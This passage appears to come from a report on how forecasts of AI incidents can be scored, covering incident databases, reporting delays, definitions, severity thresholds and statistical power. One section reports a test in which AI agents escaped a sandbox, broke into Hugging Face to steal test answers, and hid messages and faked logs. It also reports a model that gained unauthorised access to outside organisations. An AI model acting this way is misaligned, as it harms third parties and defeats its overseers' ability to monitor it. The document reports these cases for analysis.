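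Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can extract more information from the database than a formula can. By reading the entries, and without using the collision reports, they identified the arrival of the driverless-car companies Waymo and Cruise in California and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Their argument is plausible, but they already knew what had happened to Cruise and had seen the collision data, so their test has the same weakness as any other backtest.

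For driverless cars in California, the sensible choice is to score forecasts against the mandatory reports. Few other AI harms have anything similar.

### Counts, rates and the size of an entry

California's mileage figures also make it possible to separate how dangerous driverless cars are from how much they are driven. If the cars have 10 collisions in a million miles one year and 20 in four million the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved, from 10 per million miles to 5. Miles driven measure exposure, meaning the amount of opportunity for harm.

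Abraham and colleagues found that the database's count of incidents was flat between December 2020 and November 2024, the period with mileage data, while the number per million miles declined. They interpret this as a sign that wider deployment kept the count up. The decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. Counts and rates can trend differently, so a forecaster needs to know which one a question is about.

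Most AI harms have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars that eight open-source programs had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and halved the weight of old stars every 24 months. Programmers star a program because they like it or want to bookmark it, so the counts don't measure how many fake videos anyone made, and they leave out people who use commercial apps. Star counts may be good enough for studying a trend, but they would be a poor basis for scoring forecasts.

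Entries also differ enormously in how much harm they cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. They found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one person, and 12 for 2025. The model estimated that those 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all of them from a few entries that described many users at once. The total therefore grew sixfold when measured in entries, but at least five-thousandfold when measured in estimated cases.

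Mengesha and colleagues recommend fixing the unit in advance with a question of the form "Among [these people or systems] that [have this exposure], how many [harms] per [period]?" This form could also work for forecasting questions, provided somebody measures the exposure. If nobody does, forecasting the count is more honest than forecasting a rate with an invented denominator.

### Late reports

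Abraham and colleagues put the mean reporting delay for driverless-car incidents at 170 days, while the median for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the contrast, because a few very late reports can raise a mean, but reporting delays clearly differ between the two kinds of incident. A deepfake usually becomes news because someone has just seen it, whereas a crash may get attention only when a lawsuit or an investigation begins.

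With delays like these, the date rule that IARPA used for EMBERS would reward hindsight. Suppose a driverless car injures a cyclist on 1 March 2027 and the first newspaper report appears 170 days later, on 18 August. On 1 August a forecaster issues a warning of a collision on 1 March. The forecast date comes before the reported date and the predicted day is exactly right, so the warning qualifies and gets full marks for its date. Its lead time is the advance notice plus the reporting delay:

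−153 + 170 = 17 days

That lead time is more than twice IARPA's final target of seven days, even though the warning would have been issued five months after the accident. The forecaster wouldn't need to guess, because the company would have had to report the collision to the state by 11 March.

A second delay occurs between the news report and the database entry. The figures from Abraham and colleagues seem to cover only the first. One of the Kosovo videos dates from August 2025, but the editors added it in May 2026 at the earliest, at least eight months later, regardless of how quickly the local press noticed it.

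The editors added incidents 1471 to 1592 between May and July 2026. Only 41 of these 122 incidents are dated within those three months. Another 31 date from earlier in 2026, 47 date from previous years, and three have no date.

Epidemiologists account for late reports by estimating how many are still to come, a method called nowcasting. If 60% of a month's incidents have typically reached the database within three months, and it holds 30 by then, the estimated total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, and a single research project on Kosovo can break that assumption. McGregor (2026) concludes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that nowcasting AI incidents is possible "but also super hard".

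A corrected count is useful for building a baseline, because without the correction the most recent months always appear to have had fewer incidents than they did. It is less suitable for scoring forecasts, because they would be judged against another estimate, and the choice of correction could change which forecaster scores best.

### Counts that change later

Totals for past years keep changing in both databases. At least 37 of the incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 are dated 2025. Those alone would raise Stanford HAI's count of 362 for that year by about 10%. Stanford HAI warns that its totals may not match the database's current ones.

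The OECD classified events with older machine-learning software until November 2024. It then switched to language models and began relabelling earlier entries. This should eventually make the series more consistent, but until the relabelling is finished, the count for early 2024 depends on when someone checks it.

Even the monitor's overall total can fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. That is a drop of about 580, although the monitor normally gains more than 20 entries a day. The likely cause is that old entries were relabelled or merged. A forecast that the total would pass 17,500 by mid-September would have been scored right or wrong depending on when the total was checked.

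Snapshots solve this part of the problem. Atherton and McGregor advise editors who work from a saved copy of their database to record its date and to check anything important against the live site. An evaluator should record the date but not check the live site, because once a question names a snapshot, later corrections shouldn't alter the score. The evaluator must still decide how long to wait before taking the snapshot. A snapshot from the day after the forecast period would miss most of the AI Incident Database's late entries, while one from a year later would include many more but delay every score by a year. The OECD's monitor has a four-day window, so a snapshot of it could be taken much earlier.

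### A question about healthcare

Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) has already asked forecasters how many the OECD would report for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May 2026. Good Judgment Open planned to take the answer from the OECD monitor's chart, filtered to that industry category, once the May figures were available.

The question gave two earlier totals for the same months. There were 9 + 15 + 17 + 18 = 59 in 2024, and 18 + 26 + 27 + 32 = 103 in 2025. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges, and on the opening day, 11 February, the crowd's forecast was:

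| Incidents and hazards | Crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75 to 104 | 7% |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

The crowd expected modest growth. Repeating the previous year's total would have given a forecast of 103, just below the crowd's favoured range. Repeating the previous year's growth of 75% would have given 180, in a range to which the crowd assigned a probability of only 2%. Both baselines are simple and defensible, so a claim that the crowd had beaten "the base rate" would mean little unless someone had chosen one of them beforehand.

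The 75% growth figure is doubtful because the OECD changed how it classifies events. It originally classified events from early 2024 with its old software and those from early 2025 with language models. Unless it had relabelled the 2024 entries before the question's author read the chart, some of the rise may come from this change.

In other respects the question was well designed. It specified the source, the filter and the period, and it used a monitor that fills in each month quickly. But it didn't fix a date for reading the chart, and it relied on o3-mini to classify events as healthcare. The forecast period also began ten days before the question opened, and forecasting continued until the end of May, when most of the answer was already on the chart. A fair test of foresight would score only forecasts made before 1 February.

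The missing reading date could greatly change the forecast's score, because relabelling a single entry could move the chart's count from 134 to 135. Under a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all five ranges and runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), the opening-day forecast would get a very good score of 0.12 if the chart showed 134 and a bad score of 1.20 if it showed 135.

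## Deciding whether an AI incident has happened

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from one of its tests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, and had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Agents built on the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. The break-in injured nobody and did little financial damage.

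Whether this event fulfilled a forecast of a serious AI incident for that month depends on the definition of "serious AI incident."

### One break-in, five definitions

| Definition | What it covers | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system | An incident |
| OECD | Harm that AI causes, directly or indirectly, to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | An incident if the intrusion itself was a harm, otherwise a hazard |
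| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 ("critical safety incident") | Injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model | No, according to the state |
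| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | Presumably no |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident and finds that most official ones require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. The OECD classifies potential harms separately, as hazards.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, which OpenAI did disclose to the EU's AI Office. The paper adds that similar incidents may not be reportable in future. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

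California's law covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require physical injury or a catastrophe. The fourth, deception, applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and thereby demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the break-in might meet the first two conditions but that the third would be hard to meet. On 10 August a state official told a hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

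Later that month, outside investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes the case for deception much stronger but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. A forecasting question based on this law would therefore need a cutoff date for new evidence.

It would also need to name a version of the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has asked the state to cover models still in training or testing if their conduct could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. If the state agrees, a similar break-in in 2027 could count even though this one didn't.

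### What the public can see

California has required developers to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives them 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it leaves out many of the deepfakes and vehicle accidents in the public databases. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as also having enacted incident-reporting laws, and both use California's definition.

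The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027.

This rules out many otherwise sensible questions. Nobody outside the government could reliably resolve "Will a developer report a critical safety incident in March 2027?" A question about whether the next annual report mentions any such incident might work, if the state publishes the report. But a count of zero could mean either that no incidents occurred or that companies didn't report them. The chair of the committee that held the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

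The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Outsiders learn about individual reports haphazardly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* could reveal that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", only because a Commission spokesperson confirmed it to a journalist. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

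Public forecasts therefore need public evidence, usually news reports, company announcements or the incident databases, and people can disagree about all of them.

### Did AI cause it?

In December 2024 the *Forbes* columnist Rob Toews predicted that the first real AI safety incident would happen in 2025. Someone created a market on the prediction at Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. The market, *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, would resolve according to Toews's judgment of his own prediction. The price stood at 40%, but one trader would have bet it down to 20% if the criteria had been stricter and someone else had been the judge.

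The trader then created a stricter market on Manifold, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* It defined "deadly", "serious" and "cybersecurity" incidents and listed many exclusions. It required incidents due to "misaligned" agents to include an unambiguous demonstration that the AI had acted maliciously and intentionally. Another trader objected that nothing would ever meet this standard, and that the result would "say more about the resolver than the question".

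At one point traders put the chance of a serious incident of this kind at 47%. That could mean a 94% chance of an incident and a 50% chance that the market's creator would accept the evidence, or a 59% chance of an incident and an 80% chance of acceptance. Someone who wants to know how dangerous AI agents are would much rather know the two probabilities separately.

The sites also use different tests of causation. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts an incident only if it wouldn't have happened without AI. The creator of the 2025 market rejected that test as too speculative and asked for official confirmation that AI was directly involved. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write emails that trick a company into paying $2 million, and the police confirm it. The case passes the test of direct involvement, but the theft might have happened without AI,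 because the criminal could perhaps have written equally good emails without help.

Sometimes nobody can say what would have happened without AI. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten cases through criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. One case concerned the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. There is no way to establish for each conversation whether the person would have been fine without it. Another case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which the team discarded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology.

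Questions about financial damage have a further problem because markets react to news about AI. In a discussion of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts, someone asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek went viral would count as an AI disaster. It probably wouldn't, but two of the compared questions didn't explicitly exclude it.

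### Does a near miss count?

Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in to other services. Gomez and colleagues found that the exposure did little harm but could have done a great deal. The AI Incident Database lists it, but the 2025 Manifold market excluded any vulnerability that somebody reported and fixed before it did damage.

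Even the database excludes some dangers that nobody has exploited. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call these "issues" and give the example of researchers who altered a stop sign to fool image-recognition software. A car that misread such a sign and nearly hit someone would be an incident.

Near misses are worth counting because they are probably more common than disasters, which gives forecasters more outcomes to be tested on, and because they can reveal a danger while there is still time to act. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting for deaths.

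Near misses are easy to hide. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most of the warning signs but have the least incentive to report them. A death usually leaves a body, a family and a police file, while an agent that escapes its sandbox and does nothing further may leave only a log on the developer's servers. A forecast of near misses is therefore partly a forecast of how candid companies will be. It might be better to ask about near misses separately than to add them to a count of harms.

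### One incident or many?

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but most people would call it one incident. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, a model from the AI developer Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Someone could count that as one incident because one model was responsible, or as three because there were three victims.

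The numbers can differ by far more than that. In early 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The AI Incident Database has one entry for this. McGregor and colleagues proposed the term "variant" for an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one, so that editors could record repetitions without inflating the count.

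The rule for counting incidents can matter more than the forecaster's skill when a question asks how many occurred, and it can reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose that over a year a chatbot encourages 60 people to kill themselves, and all of them do. Under California's definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". The 60 deaths exceed that threshold if the chatbot's behaviour counts as one incident, but not if each death counts as a separate incident.

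The EU's rules for financial companies avoid some of this by requiring them to combine computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Their method also groups incidents only within a fixed period, so that an evaluator can't keep adding deaths for years until the total reaches a threshold.

### How severe was it?

Thresholds for a major AI disaster vary widely. One comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy in late 2025, and the institute asked them for forecasts every month.

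Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters put the chance that it comes by 2035 at 50%, and by 2031 at 25%. For the median expert, that implies a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

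A Metaculus question on whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 has a much higher threshold for deaths. It appears beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023).

| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage treated as equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 (or serious injuries) | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
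| Manifold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |

The last column divides the damage threshold by the number of deaths, and Manifold's rules state its figure explicitly. An AI error that shut down part of a power grid, cost $5 billion and killed nobody would count for Manifold but not for LEAP. LEAP would count a train crash that killed 60 people and did little other damage, but Manifold would exclude it because its rules would value the deaths at only $600 million. Forecasts from the two sites therefore can't be compared as if they were about the same event.

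LEAP's forecasters often named military systems as a likely cause of a major AI disaster, behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. Whether a military incident counts depends on what "AI-driven" means. According to press reports that Gomez and colleagues cite, the Israeli military used AI systems to identify targets. If the deaths of intended targets count, someone could argue that such a disaster happened before the survey began. The 2025 Manifold market explicitly excluded deaths of intended targets.

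Some harms don't fit these scales. Gomez and colleagues used a five-level severity scale on which only the top two levels justified an international response. The Grok images and the distress among ChatGPT users each reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none, because the scale did not describe humiliation or emotional dependence well. The team still recorded both as passing the severity test, apparently because it judged the combined harm to be worse than any single category showed. That seems sensible, but a forecaster who had relied on the written scale would have been marked wrong.

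### A restriction that did not count

LEAP also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not resolve the question, because the models had already been released and the criteria required a restriction on release.

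The institute was right to follow the question's wording. Yet many people would have said that a forecaster who expected governments to start blocking powerful models had been proved right within days. A forecaster who gave 25% by 2028 would get a Brier score of 0.56 if the question resolved "yes" and 0.06 if it resolved "no" at the deadline. The difference comes from the word "release", which the question's writers probably chose without imagining that a government might act shortly after a release.

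Treating the order as close enough would have been worse, because it would have let the institute decide after the event which forecasters deserved credit. A better remedy is to write a second question for next time that also covers restrictions on access to released models.

### Why mistakes matter more for rare events

Suppose an evaluator reviews 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are real incidents. The evaluator marks all 100 as incidents but also wrongly marks 99 (1%) of the other 9,900. The event record then contains 199 incidents, almost half of them false, even though the evaluator was right about 99% of the cases.

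If b is the share of cases that are real and f is the share of the rest wrongly marked "yes", the false share of the record is:

f(1 − b) / [b + f(1 − b)]

If b were 50% instead of 1%, as it might be for common events, only about 1% of the entries in the same evaluator's record would be false. Missing 1% of the real incidents would do much less damage, because it would remove only one entry out of 100.

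The false entries also distort the scores. A perfect forecaster would give 100% to every real incident and 0% to everything else. The 99 false entries would raise this forecaster's average Brier score from 0 to 0.0099. A baseline that always forecasts the recorded rate of 1.99% scores 0.0195, so the perfect forecaster's skill score would be only about 0.49. The penalty would be infinite under the logarithmic score.

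If the evaluator's mistakes raised the recorded incident rate from 1% to about 2%, a forecaster who always gave the true rate of 1% would seem to underestimate the risk by half, while one who always said 2% would look almost perfectly calibrated.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to name a source in advance. In the 2025 Manifold market's discussion, a trader suggested using one of the public incident repositories, and the creator agreed to monitor them. A firmer rule would count an event if the AI Incident Database has an entry for it on a set date. This would settle most disputes, but forecasters would then be predicting what the database's editors notice and accept.

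Several severity thresholds are better than one. If forecasters answer separate questions about incidents with at least one, 10 and 50 deaths, a dispute over whether 48 or 52 people died affects only the last question. Deaths and financial losses should also have separate questions, so that nobody has to convert deaths into dollars. The EU's rules for financial companies use several measures, such as whether a failure affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts longer than 24 hours.

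Deciding whether an incident has happened will still take some judgement, so the organisers should name the adjudicators before the first forecast. Adjudicators should have no money or reputation at stake, so someone like Toews could not judge his own prediction. They should also decide without seeing the forecasts, or they may be tempted to help a forecaster they admire.

Using a large panel to settle a question can still cause problems. One LEAP question asked people to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress as the best match to reality, and a later vote by the panel was to settle it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the answers don't show how probable people think each scenario is.

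It is a mistake to read a forecast of a panel's vote share as the probability of a scenario. Suppose there are two scenarios, and someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance but expects 90% of the panel to recognise whichever scenario happens. The most likely share of votes for rapid progress is then 10% and the expected share is 34%, neither of which matches the 30% probability. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out this mistake.

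Before launch, two adjudicators should independently judge the same set of past cases, including many difficult ones. The ten cases from Gomez and colleagues would be a good start, especially since the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some differently. The share of cases on which the adjudicators agree isn't an adequate measure of reliability, because they will agree on nearly every case when incidents are rare. If both make mistakes independently at the same rates as the evaluator in the example above, they will agree on 98% of the cases, but Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, will be only about 0.50.

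Requiring both to say "yes" before an event enters the record would then cut the false entries from 99 to about one. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a misleading news story can fool both adjudicators. If half of their false alarms had shared causes like this, about a third of the record would still be false. The rule would also exclude real incidents, 19% of them if each adjudicator independently missed 10%.

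Questions are hardest to resolve when the evidence never becomes clear. Manifold lets a market's creator void such a question by resolving it as "N/A", so that nobody gains or loses. For rare incidents, this biases the record. A question about a month in which nothing happened is easy to resolve as "no", while doubts usually arise when something did happen, so voided questions are more likely than the others to involve a real incident.

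Suppose that of 1,000 questions, 980 have a clear "no", 10 have a clear "yes" and 10 are disputed. A full investigation would show that six of the disputed incidents were real, so the true rate is 1.6%. If the evaluator voids the disputed questions, the recorded rate is 10 out of 990, or 1.0%. A forecaster who always said 1% will then score better than one who always said 1.6%, even though 1.6% was the true rate.

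Counting every disputed case as "no" also gives 1.0%, and counting every one as "yes" gives 2.0%. None of these rules is neutral, but an evaluator can score the forecasts under both of these counts. If the same forecaster wins both times, the disputes don't affect the ranking. If the winner changes, the test hasn't shown who was better, and the evaluator should report that instead of choosing a rule after seeing the scores.

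## How many events a live test of rare incidents needs

EMBERS had "hundreds of events every month" to forecast, according to Muthiah and colleagues. There may be a few severe AI incidents a year, or none, depending on the definition. Even a fair live test of forecasts about them could produce too few outcomes to distinguish a skilled forecaster from a lucky one.

### A power calculation

Suppose a trial asks many yes-or-no questions about rare incidents, and the baseline gives every question a 2% chance. A skilled, calibrated forecaster gives 11% to a tenth of the questions and 1% to the rest. In 1,000 questions, 11 of the 100 that got 11% resolve "yes", and so do 9 of the other 900. That makes 20 events, the same number the baseline predicts, so the forecaster's only advantage is knowing which questions are more likely to resolve "yes".

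The gain on each question is the baseline's score minus the forecaster's, so a positive gain means the forecaster did better.

| Forecast and outcome | Share of questions | Gain, Brier | Gain, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11%, event happens | 1.1% | +0.1683 | +1.705 |
| 11%, no event | 8.9% | −0.0117 | −0.096 |
| 1%, event happens | 0.9% | −0.0197 | −0.693 |
| 1%, no event | 89.1% | +0.0003 | +0.010 |
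| Average gain | | 0.0009 | 0.0130 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.0181 | 0.1925 |

With the Brier score, the standard deviation is about 20 times the average gain, so luck swamps skill on any single question. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, the average gain must be at least 1.645 of these reduced standard deviations above zero. For the forecaster to pass 80% of the time (80% "power"), the expected gain must be another 0.842 above that, or 2.487 in all. Solving for n gives:

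n = (2.487 × standard deviation ÷ average gain)²

With the Brier score, the test needs (2.487 × 0.0181 ÷ 0.0009)², or about 2,500 questions, which would include 50 events at a rate of 2%. With the logarithmic score, it needs (2.487 × 0.1925 ÷ 0.0130)², or about 1,360 questions and 27 events. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that average gains follow a bell curve, and here most of the benefit comes from 1.1% of the questions.

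At three severe incidents a year, a live test would take about 17 years to accumulate 50 events and nine years to accumulate 27. If EMBERS had 300 protests a month, it accumulated 50 every five days.

The calculation is a simple case of the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two forecasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain why the logarithmic score does well in this test. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the most powerful way to choose between two fully specified hypotheses is to compare the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened. The logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities is the difference between the two logarithmic scores.

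However, the logarithmic score is more sensitive to mistakes in the event record. Paleka and colleagues give a toy example in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the evaluator records a share η of the outcomes wrongly. Forecasters get a better score if they never go below 2η/(1 + 2η), even when they believe the probability is lower. With 1% of outcomes wrong, that floor is about 2%, which would seriously distort a trial where most honest forecasts are around 1%.

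The number of events needed also depends heavily on how much the forecaster knows. If the forecaster could assign a probability of only 5% to the most likely tenth of the questions and about 1.7% to the rest, the Brier test would need about 11,000 questions and 220 events.

Even tests with ordinary questions can be too small to show which forecasters are better. Metaculus reported that professional forecasters beat the bots by 1.25 points per question in spring 2026, with a one-sided p-value of 0.247. If the two teams were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37 points. Detecting a true lead of 1.25 points with 80% power would have taken about 13 times as many questions.

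Far fewer events are enough to test the weaker claim that incidents are more common where the forecaster expects them. The test counts how many events fall in the tenth of questions with the highest forecasts. With seven events, a forecaster with no insight would have a 2.6% chance of seeing three or more fall there, while the skilled forecaster would have an 85% chance. At three events a year, collecting seven would take a little over two years.

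However, someone who gave those same questions 50% instead of 11% would also pass, despite greatly overstating the risk. The scoring rules are harder to satisfy because they also depend on the size of the probabilities. On the questions given 11%, the forecaster's Brier score beats the baseline's only if more than 6.5% resolve "yes", so a rate slightly above 2% isn't enough.

### When nothing happens

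If a trial runs for years without a severe incident, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true rate. When each of n independent questions has probability p of an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A true rate above 3/n would therefore produce no events less than about 5% of the time.

After three years of monthly questions without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is 3/36, or about 8% a month. That is compatible with nearly one disaster a year. Ruling out a rate of 2% a month would take about 150 months without an event, or twelve and a half years.

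When no incidents occur, the lowest forecast always scores best, so scores aren't much help in comparing forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an incident each month and another gives 3%. The chance of 36 months without an incident is 70% if the first is right and 33% if the second is, so such a record favours the lower forecast by only about two to one.

A short record can expose very bad forecasts, but it is much better at catching extreme errors than at distinguishing a 1% chance from a 3% chance. If a forecaster gave an incident a 10% chance every month and those forecasts were right, there would be only a 2% chance of going 36 months without one. If a forecaster gave 0.1% to each of 100 independent events and those forecasts were right, the odds against two or more happening would be over 200 to one.

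Testing forecasts of a single, very severe event takes even longer. LEAP's question about a major AI disaster runs until the end of 2050 and will produce one outcome.

### One cause, many incidents

The power calculation assumed independent questions, but AI incidents often share a cause. Suppose a developer releases a model that is unusually good at cloning voices, and twenty large frauds follow. A forecaster who gave 11% to each of the twenty questions made only one good guess, about the model, even though it looks like twenty good forecasts.

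Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective number of questions = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of questions in each group that shares a cause, and ρ is the correlation between the gains of two questions in the same group. Suppose the trial's 2,500 questions fall into groups of 50, perhaps because all the questions asked in one month depend on the same few models. A correlation of only 0.1 makes the denominator 5.9, so the 2,500 questions provide as much information as about 424 independent ones. The trial would need about 14,750 questions and 295 events to regain its original power.

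Overlapping forecasts cause the same problem. If a forecaster estimates each month the chance of a disaster over the next twelve months, consecutive forecasts share eleven of their twelve months. A year of these forecasts contains roughly as much information as a single forecast. The Diebold–Mariano test can allow for this by adding the correlations between nearby forecasts to its estimate of the variance, as Lerch and colleagues describe, but the correction can't recover the missing information.

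Forecasters can also gain by gambling when events share a cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether every coin in a later series will land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. One forecaster always says 67%, another always says 33%, and a third says 50%, which is the honest forecast for someone who hasn't seen the hidden toss. If the coins favour heads, the average logarithmic score is 0.64 for the 67% forecaster, 0.87 for the 33% forecaster and 0.69 for the honest one (lower is better). If they favour tails, the two gamblers swap scores. The honest forecaster becomes less likely to win as more coins are added, and almost never wins a long contest.

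In a trial of AI incident forecasts, many outcomes might depend on one unknown, such as whether the next generation of AI agents turns out to be dangerous. Someone who assumes it will be, and raises every forecast accordingly, could look brilliant or foolish for years because of one guess. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own issue date, so that no single unknown decides the result. This is good advice, but every extra period needs events of its own.

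### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to notice forecasts of rare disasters only after a disaster has happened. A group of scientists failed to warn the public before an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it, usually without checking how many other crises they had predicted.

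If people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has occurred, forecasters score best by predicting catastrophe every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. When a yes-or-no question is scored only if the answer is "yes", a forecaster who believes the probability of "yes" is p and states q expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − q)², which is lowest when q is 100%, whatever p is.

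They also demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated observations of a quantity that averages zero. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each observation. The "extremist" had the same knowledge but always added 2.5 to the forecast, and the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The table gives their mean squared errors:

| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5% only |
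|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist ranks by far the worst on all the observations but first on the highest 5% of them. Forecasts stated as probabilities have the same problem, although it fades when events are highly predictable, which AI disasters probably aren't.

Giving disasters extra weight also distorts the incentives, though less severely. If the organisers count each question that resolves "yes" w times, a forecaster who believes the probability is p does best by stating wp/(wp + 1 − p). With a weight of ten, a forecaster who believes 2% does best by stating 17%. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores that emphasise extreme outcomes without this flaw, but in their simulations these generally had no more power than ordinary scores, so they don't make up for a shortage of events.

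Evaluators can safely select questions by forecast, but selecting them by outcome biases the test. They can take every question to which a forecaster gave more than 10% and check how many resolved "yes". If they instead take every disaster and check who gave it more than 10%, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to have underestimated the danger. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) illustrates this with a shop manager who picks out days when strawberries ran out by midday. Demand on those days was bound to be higher than a good forecast, because the manager picked them for their high demand. EMBERS's test on surprising events, which ignored false alarms in quiet months, had a similar weakness.

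### Earthquakes

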